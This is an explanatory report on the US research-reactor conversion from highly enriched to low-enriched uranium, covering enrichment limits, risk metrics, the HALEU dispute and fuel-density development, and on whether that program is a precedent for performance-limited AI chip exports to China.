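# Converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium as a precedent for capability-limited export chips

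## Research reactors, enriched uranium and AI chips

Research reactors are small nuclear reactors that scientists run for their neutrons rather than for electricity. Many used to run on uranium that could go into a nuclear weapon, and some still do. Since 1978 a program led by the United States has been replacing that fuel with uranium too weakly enriched for a weapon, while trying to keep the reactors as useful as before. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors on which companies build and run systems such as chatbots. American chip companies have since sold, or tried to sell, accelerators there that are held below a legal performance limit. The best known is Nvidia's H20. The two policies look broadly similar, and the first has a record of nearly fifty years.

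### What a research reactor is for

Research reactors are operated to produce neutrons, the uncharged particles released when a uranium nucleus splits. Their heat is a by-product, whereas a power station uses its reactor's heat to drive a turbine. Christensen (2025), in *Research Reactor Safety*, counts 227 research reactors in operation in June 2025, using the database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. IAEA lecture slides put their typical power between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts, while a large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat.

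Research reactors are most often used for teaching, and many are at universities, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a study that the US Congress ordered. Engineers also use them to test materials, placing a sample of steel or new fuel in or beside the core and measuring how radiation affects its strength, swelling and ductility. They need to know this before using the material in a power reactor. Physicists direct beams of neutrons from the core through tubes to study materials under extreme temperatures, pressures and magnetic fields.

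Hospitals depend on research reactors too. The IAEA describes technetium-99m as the most widely used radioisotope in medicine, mainly for diagnostic imaging. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, which producers make by irradiating pieces of uranium, called targets, in a reactor. Half of any molybdenum-99 decays within 66 hours, and half of any technetium-99m within 6 hours, so nobody can stockpile either isotope and the reactors have to keep producing.

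Neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a unit area each second, is the most important figure for nearly all of this work. The IAEA slides give a typical range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. A higher flux produces more isotope in a day and ages a test sample faster. A beam experiment may also need a higher flux for its signal to stand out from the noise.

### Why designers wanted highly enriched fuel

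Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a reactor's chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which contributes little to the reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Enriched uranium is classed as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if that share is 20 percent or more, and as low-enriched uranium (LEU) if it is lower. The threshold reflects how quickly the amount of uranium needed for a bomb grows as enrichment falls. Weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent or more. Reactors converted from HEU typically use LEU enriched to 19.75 percent, just below the threshold.

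HEU appeals to reactor designers because it allows a smaller core. A reactor's power determines how many nuclei split each second, and so how many neutrons are released. If the same number of nuclei split inside a smaller core, more neutrons cross each square centimetre. But a small core still has to hold enough uranium-235 to sustain the reaction, and uranium-238 takes up room. A kilogram of uranium-235 comes with 75 grams of other uranium at 93 percent enrichment, and with about four kilograms at 19.75 percent.

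Unfortunately a bomb designer also wants a lot of uranium-235 in a small volume. The National Academies make the point directly: the property that gives HEU fuel its compact core and high flux also makes it attractive for a rudimentary nuclear weapon. Lowering the enrichment therefore costs a reactor something unless some other feature of the fuel changes to make up for it. (The main remedy was to pack more uranium into the same volume.)

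### How HEU fuel spread, and the program to replace it

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan of 1953 promised other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the United States offered them research reactors with fuel enriched to 20 percent, when its own research reactors typically ran on weapon-grade uranium. In 1958 it began to export HEU as well, mainly so that foreign reactors would perform better. As the National Academies observe, this in effect converted those reactors from LEU to HEU, so the later program partly reversed an earlier conversion.

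US exports of HEU peaked at nearly three tons a year in the late 1960s, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). For the early 1970s, *Global Threat Reduction Initiative*, a short history from Argonne National Laboratory, which came to lead the US conversion work, gives an average of about 1,200 kilograms a year. Many of the receiving reactors could have managed with LEU, but HEU was easy to get and few people in Washington worried about it. The Soviet Union used weapon-grade uranium at home but capped the fuel it exported to its own clients at 80 percent enrichment, still far above the HEU threshold.

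India's nuclear test in 1974 led governments to re-examine all their nuclear exports. The device used plutonium, not HEU, but it showed that a country could use civilian nuclear help to build an explosive. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to agree on rules. In the United States, the Ford and Carter administrations asked scientists for a technical way to reduce the use of HEU, and in 1978 the Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program, with Argonne as lead laboratory. An international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which the IAEA hosted from 1978 to 1980, also recommended lower enrichment, preferably to 20 percent or less. Japan, France and Germany, all major users of American-supplied reactors, joined the effort with their own research.

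*Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* (Travelli, 1994), written at Argonne, describes the program's aim as LEU fuels that could replace HEU without significant penalties in experimental performance, cost or safety. At first the program covered only foreign reactors above one megawatt that the United States was supplying with HEU, because their cores held several kilograms of the material and needed regular refuelling. By the mid-1980s it had added American reactors, and its list included about 70 reactors, some 28 of them in the United States.

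The Soviet Union also had a program to lower the enrichment of the fuel it exported. Travelli reports that a Soviet institute had been working on this since 1978, and that the Americans learned of it only on a visit in March 1993. The National Academies date the program to 1980. The program lowered the enrichment to 36 percent, and work on fuel below 20 percent stopped in 1988.

The American effort, called the conversion program here, has since moved twice, to the Global Threat Reduction Initiative in 2004 and the Office of Material Management and Minimization in 2015. After the attacks of September 2001, its managers worried less about states diverting fuel and more about terrorists stealing it, and they expanded their list to include reactors of non-American origin. According to Argonne National Laboratory, operators have converted more than 70 reactors from HEU and closed nearly 30 others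 that used it.

Conversion here means replacing a reactor's HEU fuel with LEU fuel, and the program counts a reactor as converted once the first LEU assembly is in the core. The National Academies point out that shutting down an HEU reactor would serve nonproliferation just as well, but the program did not set out to close reactors. It needed the operators' cooperation, and it sought it by promising that performance and running costs would stay about the same. Conversion resembles chip sales because of this promise, which a policy of simple denial would not have needed.

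### What an AI accelerator does

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Using it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of those numbers together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games, suit this work because they carry out many multiplications at the same time. An accelerator is a processor built for such arithmetic. Nvidia makes most of them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's share of data-centre GPU sales at over 90 percent.

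Developers use accelerators to train models and to run them. In training, the chips run text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, adjust its parameters slightly and repeat. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 200 years of continuous running, so developers divide large training runs among thousands of chips.

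A chip's usefulness for either job depends on its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations the chip performs per second. The US export rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which weights operations by the bit length of the numbers. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read and write its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data.

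Arithmetic speed gets the headlines, but for inference it is often the wrong number to look at. Patel and Singh divide inference into two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed sets the pace. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the parameters from memory again. They use a standard formula for the speed a chip can reach:

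attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B is its memory bandwidth. I is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it fetches. When I is below P/B, the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

Llama 3 70B fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and each new token takes about 140 billion operations, so I is about 1. On a system with 10¹⁵ operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, P/B is 250. Reading the parameters takes 35 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. One user therefore gets at most about 29 tokens a second, and doubling the arithmetic speed would barely change that. Serving many users together raises total output because the system can read the parameters once for all of them. The gain is limited because the system must also reread a separate working record of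 each conversation at every step. For this model, the record reaches about 43 gigabytes in a conversation of 128,000 tokens.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. A rule that caps arithmetic speed but not memory will therefore restrict some uses more than others.

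Interconnect matters most in training, where chips must constantly share the adjustments they have calculated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text in and out, but not the traffic of a large training run spread over many groups. The design is for policing a future treaty, and they warn that better methods of distributed training could undermine this kind of control. Still, it shows that a hardware limit can in principle separate one use of a chip from another, somewhat as lower enrichment separates reactor fuel from bomb material.

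The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia first slowed the links between chips in the A800 and H800, which it made for China, and later cut the processing cores of the H20 while keeping its memory fast. These are downgraded chips, which a company deliberately builds or configures to fall below an export limit. The H200, which the US government has also opened to possible sale, is an older-generation chip, a full-strength product that newer ones outperform. "Limited chips" covers both kinds when companies sell them under a performance ceiling.

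### Licences, and two ways of reviewing them

An export licence is a government's written permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, issues these licences for accelerators. Under the bureau's procedure, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review an application, and any of them that disagrees with the outcome can appeal, ultimately to the President. The government may attach conditions to a licence and may revoke it without notice.

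The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. Officials previously applied a presumption of denial, which the law firm Fenwick explains as meaning that refusal was almost certain. They now weigh each application on its facts, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions, including independent testing of the chips in the United States. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. A seller still needs a licence for every such export, and the government can still refuse.

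### The question

Reactor conversion and capability-limited export chips both let a recipient keep a civilian use while withholding a dangerous capability. A university can continue its neutron experiments without holding material for a bomb, and if the chip policy works, a Chinese company can keep running AI services without the computing power that the US government fears.

The answer depends partly on how well each danger is defined. HEU is dangerous because someone with enough of it can build a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chip controls have broader stated aims: to limit China's military use of advanced computing, slow its development of competing technology and preserve the American lead. There is no physical threshold at which that lead is lost.

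Here, "precedent" means evidence about how capability limits work in practice: what users give up, why recipients accept or refuse the limits, and how well the limits hold up as technology advances. The reactor record is not a precedent in the legal sense of a past decision that binds later ones. It can strengthen or weaken a forecast about chips, but it can't prove that selling limited chips is right.

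## The 20 percent enrichment limit

The 20 percent limit dates to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. Brown and Glaser (2016) trace how he arrived at it in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*. After Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, the National Security Council directed that fuel for research reactors abroad should be "of less than weapons grade". That term had no official definition, so Hafstad had to propose one.

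According to the estimates available to Hafstad, uranium below about 5 percent enrichment could not sustain a nuclear explosion in any amount. Information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos indicated that 10 percent material was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad called it "safe in any quantity". He recommended exporting uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent only if each country's total holdings stayed below a cap, which was lower for higher enrichments. In theory a country at its cap could make one small weapon, but Hafstad thought this would "require the utmost ingenuity".

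The limit was set above 10 percent so that reactors would perform well. Hafstad estimated that a reactor running on 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the American reactors of the time, which ran on weapon-grade fuel. Brown and Glaser infer that he chose 20 percent to preserve reactor performance and relied on the cap to deal with the extra risk.

The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most countries would want very small reactors and could mostly manage with 10 percent fuel. Many buyers chose 20 percent instead, and American companies sold them 5-megawatt reactors whose first core could use up nearly the whole national allowance. When the United States began exporting HEU in 1958, the same formula would have allowed each country too little weapon-grade fuel to run any reactor in the megawatt range, so officials abandoned it. The conversion program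 restored the 20 percent ceiling in 1978, but nobody considered restoring the cap.

By then governments were treating the ceiling as sufficient by itself, a claim Hafstad had not made. The international fuel-cycle study of 1980 called enrichment of 20 percent or less "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapon use.

### A smooth curve

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. It rises as enrichment falls, because most neutrons that hit uranium-238 don't cause fission. According to the National Academies, the critical mass is three to four times the weapon-grade figure at 45 percent enrichment and 12 to 15 times at 20 percent. A weapon made from less enriched uranium therefore needs more material, and the larger mass is also harder to turn into a working device.

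Governments chose the 20 percent line by agreement. The National Academies acknowledge that this curve has no sharp boundary, and the US Department of Energy's scale of how attractive material is to a bomb-maker has a step at 50 percent. Governments would also have to agree on any ceiling on chip performance.

### The risk metric

Critical mass alone overstates what conversion achieves, because a reactor needs more fuel if the fuel is weaker. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, took account of both effects, using calculations of how fuel burns up in a reactor. The National Academies turned the results into a simple measure:

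risk metric = B / A

A is the amount of uranium needed for one explosive device, and B is the amount of fuel the reactor uses over a given period, both relative to 93 percent enriched fuel.

| Enrichment | Material for one device (A) | Fuel used (B) | Risk metric (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 percent | about 3.4 | about 2.0 | about 0.59 |
| 27 percent | about 8.2 | about 3.3 | about 0.40 |
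| 20 percent | about 13.6 | about 4.4 | about 0.32 |

Suppose a reactor running on 93 percent fuel takes in enough uranium each year for one device. On 20 percent fuel, a device would need 13.6 times as much uranium, but the reactor would also take in 4.4 times as much each year, so it would need about three years to take in enough. On 45 percent fuel, it would need about 20 months.

Most of the gain comes early. Going from 93 to 45 percent lowers the metric by 0.41, while going from 27 to 20 percent lowers it by only 0.08. If this were all that mattered, 27 percent fuel would be nearly as good as LEU. (The National Academies used the table to support a proposal that some reactors run on 30 to 45 percent fuel for a time.)

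The figure of 4.4 may also be too low for a real conversion. In the same chapter, the National Academies estimate that a fuel assembly needs 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU to replace each kilogram of HEU, partly because the additional uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and partly because operators often have to raise a reactor's power after conversion to maintain its performance. If a converted reactor uses as many assemblies a year as before, these ratios give a metric of 0.41 to 0.69, so conversion would reduce the risk by about 30 to 60 percent, compared with nearly 70 percent in the table.

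As the National Academies note, the metric also does not account for how much harder less-enriched uranium is to use in a device. It reflects only the difficulty of collecting 13.6 times as much material, which makes LEU look more dangerous than it is. But it also leaves out the plutonium that forms in the fuel and the possibility of enriching the fuel further, and both omissions make LEU look safer than it is.

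The metric also measures only the flow of fuel through a reactor, not the stock held on site. Some research facilities, called critical assemblies, run at such low power that they use up almost no fuel, but they can hold hundreds or even thousands of kilograms of lightly irradiated HEU. A thief would care much more about that stock than about annual consumption.

### Impossible, impractical or slower

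People can easily confuse three claims about uranium enriched to just under 20 percent: that nobody could make a weapon from it, that making one would be impractical, and that making one would take longer.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary supports the claim of impossibility. It classes LEU as "indirect use" material, which someone must process further before it can go into a weapon, either by enriching it or by irradiating it to make plutonium. Brown and Glaser point out that this doesn't quite fit the 1954 analysis, in which a country with enough 20 percent uranium might, with great ingenuity, make a weapon from it directly. It is fair to call this impossible for uranium below about 5 or 6 percent enrichment, but not for fuel at 19.75 percent.

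The National Academies make the more modest claim that uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is impractical for weapons. An *Editor's Note* (2006) introducing Glaser's article similarly described 20 percent as too low for a crude nuclear device. This claim is mainly about terrorists and states with limited technical means, and it is most convincing for the small amounts of fuel in a single research reactor.

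The IAEA publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal components for a weapon. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, one to three weeks for other unirradiated forms such as oxide, one to three months for HEU in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 percent. The agency uses them to help decide how often to inspect, and it assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and made the other parts of the weapon. For such a state, replacing fresh HEU with LEU lengthens the conversion time from days or weeks to months, which gives inspectors a much better chance of detecting the work in time. The gain is smaller if the HEU is already in spent fuel.

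### Further enrichment and plutonium

Enriching natural uranium to 19.75 percent removes about 97 percent of the uranium-238 that accompanies each atom of uranium-235. A country with an enrichment plant can enrich the fuel further.

The National Academies compare a reactor running on 20 percent enriched fuel with a similar one running on 45 percent fuel. The first uses about twice as much fuel, and bringing all of it to 90 percent takes about three times as much enrichment work. But they conclude that a state with access to enrichment could process either fuel very quickly, even in a small plant that it might have kept secret. The 20 percent limit would only delay such a state. It is much more effective against a terrorist group, which has no enrichment plant. The National Academies describe the aim of conversion as making a bomb much harder to build, "perhaps to the point that only states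 can do it".

The conversion program did not aim for the lowest possible enrichment because less enriched fuel produces more plutonium, which is also a weapon material. Such fuel contains more uranium-238, which can turn into plutonium when it absorbs a neutron. In an example from the National Academies, a 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium makes enough plutonium each year for at least one weapon, though its fresh fuel is of very little concern. A similar reactor running on weapon-grade uranium makes about one-eightieth as much plutonium, but its fresh fuel for the year contains more uranium-235 than the IAEA's threshold quantity for one weapon.

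The combined danger from uranium and plutonium is lowest somewhere between these extremes. Glaser examined fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade and found that the existing limit was about right. The conversion program had followed the same principle from the start. Travelli wrote in 1978 that enrichment should be below 20 percent "but significantly greater than natural".

This is a better technical argument for 20 percent than any based on the critical mass curve, although it does not seem to be why Hafstad chose the figure. It also doesn't justify exactly 20 percent. The *Editor's Note* concedes that the best enrichment depends partly on the scenario. A state that can separate plutonium from spent fuel but cannot enrich uranium poses a different problem from one that can only enrich. LEU fuel still produces some plutonium, so a converted reactor still needs inspectors.

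### The dispute over large stocks just under 20 percent

Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Many companies now want to build smaller or more unusual reactors that need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually defined as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Most designers want 19.75 percent, the same enrichment as the fuel in converted research reactors, but in far larger amounts. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates that these projects need anywhere from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

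Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that this could defeat the purpose of the 20 percent line. Using a long-established formula and unclassified data, *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* estimates that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and warns that one of the new reactors might hold enough for it. The paper also cites J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent.

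If so, it is odd that American security rules came to exempt any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. Kemp and colleagues trace the exemption to a government study in the mid-1960s, but the details remain classified, so they can only suggest reasons. One is that research reactors each held too little HALEU for a weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. Another is that the industry representatives who advised the government wrongly expected plutonium-fuelled power reactors to become common, in which case HALEU would have added little to the danger.

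Kemp and colleagues recommend limiting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. If companies use more highly enriched fuel, Kemp and colleagues want significant quantities guarded as strictly as HEU, to prevent theft rather than merely detect it early. They also call for a new study by experts at the weapons laboratories, with independent review.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, replied in an open letter that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and credited the IAEA's inspections. It argued that building a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own, and to the authors asking for a study while already proposing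 its result.

The 60-year record is good evidence about research reactors, but they hold little fuel, and an absence of theft from small stocks is weak evidence about stocks of several tonnes. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports that Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied in January 2025 that the existing standards date from a time when HALEU was used only in small quantities.

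The Society's objection to the 12 percent estimate is stronger, because the formula needs precise values from classified weapon tests, which Kemp and colleagues had to approximate. The Society also objected that nothing in the article supported its warning that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA does estimate months for uranium below 20 percent, but only because it classifies the material as needing further processing first. If Kemp and colleagues are right that a country could use HALEU directly, the IAEA's estimate for HEU, of days or weeks, would be more relevant. The disagreement about time therefore depends mostly on whether HALEU is impractical for weapons, and the people best placed to settle that work with classified information.

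The US government accepted that the question deserved study. Hruby (2025) wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that her agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. She listed the fuel's quantity and form among the important factors, along with its enrichment and the type of reactor. IPFM, an independent group of experts on weapon materials, noted in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) that a new administration might be less open to the subject, but it expected the study to go ahead.

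Demand for the fuel has kept growing. In July 2026 the Department of Energy made its third round of HALEU allocations, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). A month later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, warned that supply might not meet near-term demand (*Nuclear Fuel*, 2026).

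A research reactor is still safer with LEU than with HEU, and Kemp and colleagues accept that the small quantity in a single research reactor would not have been practical for a weapon. But the 20 percent line seems to have worked partly because stocks were small, which Hafstad had wanted to make a condition. A single reactor core with several hundred kilograms of HALEU would contain several times the total he was willing to let any foreign country hold.

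## How denser fuel preserved reactor performance

HEU fuel left plenty of room for more uranium. When the conversion program began in 1978, the fuel-bearing layer inside a fuel plate held at most 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, less than a tenth of the density of uranium metal. Much of the remaining space was aluminium. A fuel designer can make up for lower enrichment by replacing aluminium with uranium, so that the plate holds as much uranium-235 as before. This doesn't work for a bomb, because a weapon uses solid metal and has no aluminium to replace.

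The program could therefore promise to reduce the danger without making reactors much less useful. Limited chips would need a comparable property that customers value and chip-makers can improve without adding much to the capabilities the US government fears.

### The standard for a new fuel

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study the IAEA hosted from 1978 to 1980, set criteria for reactor conversion, which the National Academies quote. Safety margins and fuel reliability should be no lower than with HEU, and neither the loss of performance nor the rise in operating costs should be "more than marginal". The study gave flux per unit of power as an example of performance, but its criteria did not quantify "marginal".

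The American program later applied a more detailed test to each fuel assembly, the bundle of plates that operators load as one unit. The assembly had to be commercially available and qualified, meaning that it had passed irradiation tests and a regulator could license it. It also had to be suitable for the particular reactor, which meant that it lasted about as long as the old assemblies, met the safety criteria and let the reactor continue its work without a significant technical or economic loss. The operator and the regulator then had to accept the fuel. If no fuel passed, the reactor could keep using HEU, so the pace of conversion came to depend on fuel development.

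Some users wanted a stricter standard than "marginal". The American Physical Society's *Neutrons for the Nation* (2018) supported conversion but said it "must not compromise neutron research and engineering capabilities". It also recommended that the government spend much more on instruments, partly to offset any loss of flux.

Engineers usually tried to keep the shape of the fuel as well. Water carries away heat through narrow channels between the plates, and each reactor's safety analysis relies on long experience with channels of a particular width. Beam tubes and experiments sit close around the core, so a larger core wouldn't fit. Most of the extra uranium therefore had to go inside plates of the same outer size.

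### How much more uranium

The National Academies estimate the amount of LEU needed to replace HEU in an assembly with this formula:

mass of LEU / mass of HEU = (93 / 19.75) × f

The first factor, about 4.7, is the ratio of the two enrichments. Replacing each kilogram of HEU with 4.7 kilograms of LEU keeps the amount of uranium-235 in the assembly the same. The second factor, f, is a penalty of 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor. It covers the neutrons lost to uranium-238 and any increase in power after conversion, since a reactor needs more uranium-235 to run at higher power for as long between refuellings. Other elements in the new fuel may also absorb neutrons. Molybdenum, for example, captures about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium.

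Multiplying 4.7 by 1.2 and by 2.0 gives the range of 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU per kilogram of HEU. (The estimate ignores the energy from plutonium that forms and splits in the fuel.)

If the fuel layer stays the same size, its uranium density has to rise by the same factor. An HEU fuel with 0.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre would need an LEU replacement with 4.5 to 7.5 grams. The densest HEU fuel of 1978, at 1.7 grams, would need a replacement with 9.6 to 16 grams, far more than any fuel of the time contained.

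### Silicide fuel

Most of the plates contain what engineers call dispersion fuel. A manufacturer spreads particles of a uranium compound through aluminium and bonds the mixture between sheets of aluminium alloy by rolling. Holmström, Baumeister and Wight (2025), in *Qualification of advanced LEU fuels for high-power research reactor conversion designs*, give its uranium density as

uranium density = d × v

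where d is the mass of uranium in each cubic centimetre of the particles and v is the share of the layer's volume that the particles fill. Manufacturers limit v to between 50 and 55 percent. Above that, plates become harder to make, and the aluminium no longer determines how the layer conducts heat and withstands stress, so a plate is more likely to fail in the reactor. Large increases in density therefore required particles that contained more uranium.

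In 1978 the main fuels were uranium aluminide, with up to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, uranium oxide, with up to 1.3, and a uranium-zirconium hydride, with 0.5. The program first raised the aluminide to 2.3 grams, the oxide to 3.2 and the hydride to 3.7. It then developed a fuel from uranium silicide, a compound of uranium and silicon, which reached 4.8 grams with particles filling only about 42 percent of the fuel layer. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found silicide fuel acceptable up to that density, but only at the power levels the tests had covered, as *Report on U3Si2-Al dispersion fuel for high-power research reactors* (2020) notes.

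Silicide was dense enough for many medium-power reactors. Operators loaded it into the Japan Materials Testing Reactor in 1994, the High Flux Reactor in the Netherlands in 2006, South Africa's SAFARI in 2009 and Poland's MARIA in 2012.

Conversion sometimes improved a reactor. The National Research Council's *Progress, Challenges, and Opportunities for Converting U.S. and Russian Research Reactors* (2012) describes how the RPI, a small research reactor in Portugal, switched to silicide in 2007. Its operators wanted the new core to last ten years, which would have taken 17 assemblies with a fuel layer of the original thickness. Making the layer 0.1 millimetres thicker reduced the number to 13. The designers also moved some of the beryllium blocks that reflect neutrons back into the core, which raised the flux at important experimental positions. The RPI was an easy case because it ran at only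 one megawatt and its peak flux was about a fiftieth of that of the most powerful research reactors.

Denser fuel could also make HEU reactors more powerful. FRM II, a German reactor near Munich that started up in 2005, runs on HEU in a high-density silicide fuel that the conversion program had originally developed for use with LEU. Its designers used the extra density to build a compact core with a very high flux, and FRM II became one of the hardest reactors in the world to convert. The program had kept many older reactors useful, but its fuel had also raised the performance that LEU would have to match.

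### The failures of dispersed uranium-molybdenum

By the end of the 1990s, the remaining problem was the high-performance research reactors, which needed a higher flux than the LEU fuels qualified by then could provide. Researchers estimated that most of these reactors would need fuel with 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and later raised the minimum for most of the American ones to 9. Silicide fuel could reach 6.5 grams only if its particles filled about 60 percent of the fuel layer, which is above the manufacturing limit.

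The program and its European partners turned to uranium alloys containing 7 to 10 percent molybdenum by weight. The molybdenum stabilizes the one crystal form of uranium that holds up well under irradiation. Particles of the alloy contain about 16 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so a dispersion fuel that is half particles by volume contains about 8 grams per cubic centimetre. The practical maximum is about 8.5.

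The first test of full-sized plates, called IRIS-1, went well. French researchers irradiated the plates in the OSIRIS reactor until about 4.5 × 10²¹ atoms had split in each cubic centimetre of fuel. The plates became only about 70 micrometres thicker, roughly the width of a human hair. The program's tests on miniature plates had also gone well, and the researchers were confident they could qualify the fuel.

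Two further tests of full-sized plates, IRIS-2 in OSIRIS and FUTURE in the Belgian reactor BR2, failed in 2003. The fuel produced 20 and 30 kilowatts per cubic centimetre in these tests, compared with 12 in IRIS-1. Plates bulged sharply before reaching 2.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, little more than half the IRIS-1 figure. This bulging, which engineers call pillowing, can narrow the water channel beside the plate. The plate may then overheat, break open and contaminate the reactor.

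In the FUTURE test, the alloy reacted with the surrounding aluminium and formed a weak layer around each particle, where large voids opened. Researchers then re-examined miniature plates from an earlier high-power test and found the same process at an early stage, but those plates had been too small to bulge.

The successful IRIS-1 test had used lower power than many reactors needed. It had also benefited from jagged fuel particles, made by grinding, which helped the fuel layer resist bulging. Later tests used smooth spheres. Grinding wasn't practical on an industrial scale because the alloy is too ductile.

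The researchers tried adding silicon to the aluminium to slow the reaction. In IRIS-3, plates with 2 percent silicon remained stable, and later tests used 4 and 6 percent, or coated the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride. These plates survived to about 4.5 × 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre but began to swell rapidly between 4.7 and 5.0 × 10²¹, even where the coating had almost entirely prevented the reaction with aluminium. The suspected cause was a change in the alloy's crystal structure. A fuel for all the European high-performance reactors had to reach 6.8 × 10²¹, including a safety margin. According to the National Academies, the results were good enough for only one of them, the reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble.

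A single fuel experiment typically takes two to four years, because researchers have to design it, make the fuel plates, irradiate them for 6 to 12 months or more, let them cool for 6 to 9 months and examine them behind heavy shielding. Extra staff can't speed up the irradiation or the radioactive decay. Many tests also have to take place in the high-performance reactors that the fuel is meant to convert, such as BR2, because few others can reproduce the conditions.

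### Solid foil

Uranium-molybdenum fuel is densest without an aluminium matrix. This monolithic fuel is a thin, solid foil of the alloy inside the plate. With 10 percent molybdenum, it contains about 15.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and the National Academies put the maximum for such alloys at 15.9. Both figures are close to the 16 grams calculated from the mass ratio for the hardest case.

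The first miniature plates often failed because the aluminium cladding peeled away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between them solved this, and later plates survived even when nearly all of their uranium-235 had split. Monolithic fuel therefore performed better under irradiation than dispersed uranium-molybdenum, but it was harder to make.

The manufacturer casts an ingot, covers it with zirconium, seals it in a steel container and hot-rolls it. It then takes out the foil, cold-rolls it, cuts it to size, encloses it in aluminium alloy and bonds the layers under heat and pressure. Because the density of the foil is fixed, plates that need less uranium must have thinner foils. In an existing dispersion plate, the manufacturer can use fewer particles instead.

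The US program nevertheless chose monolithic fuel for all of its high-performance reactors, because dispersed uranium-molybdenum wasn't dense enough for some of them and a single fuel would let them share the cost of development and production. The National Academies' estimates of the enrichment that different reactors would need with each fuel show why density mattered so much:

| Reactor | Silicide, 4.8 g/cm³ | Silicide, 5.8 g/cm³ | Dispersed uranium-molybdenum | Monolithic uranium-molybdenum |
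|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR2, Belgium | about 27% | about 22% | LEU | LEU |
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | 35–40% | about 30% | 25–30% | LEU |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Tennessee | 35–40% | about 30% | 25–30% | LEU |
| University of Missouri | about 45% | about 40% | about 35% | LEU |
| FRM II, Germany | 50–60% | 35% | 30% | LEU |

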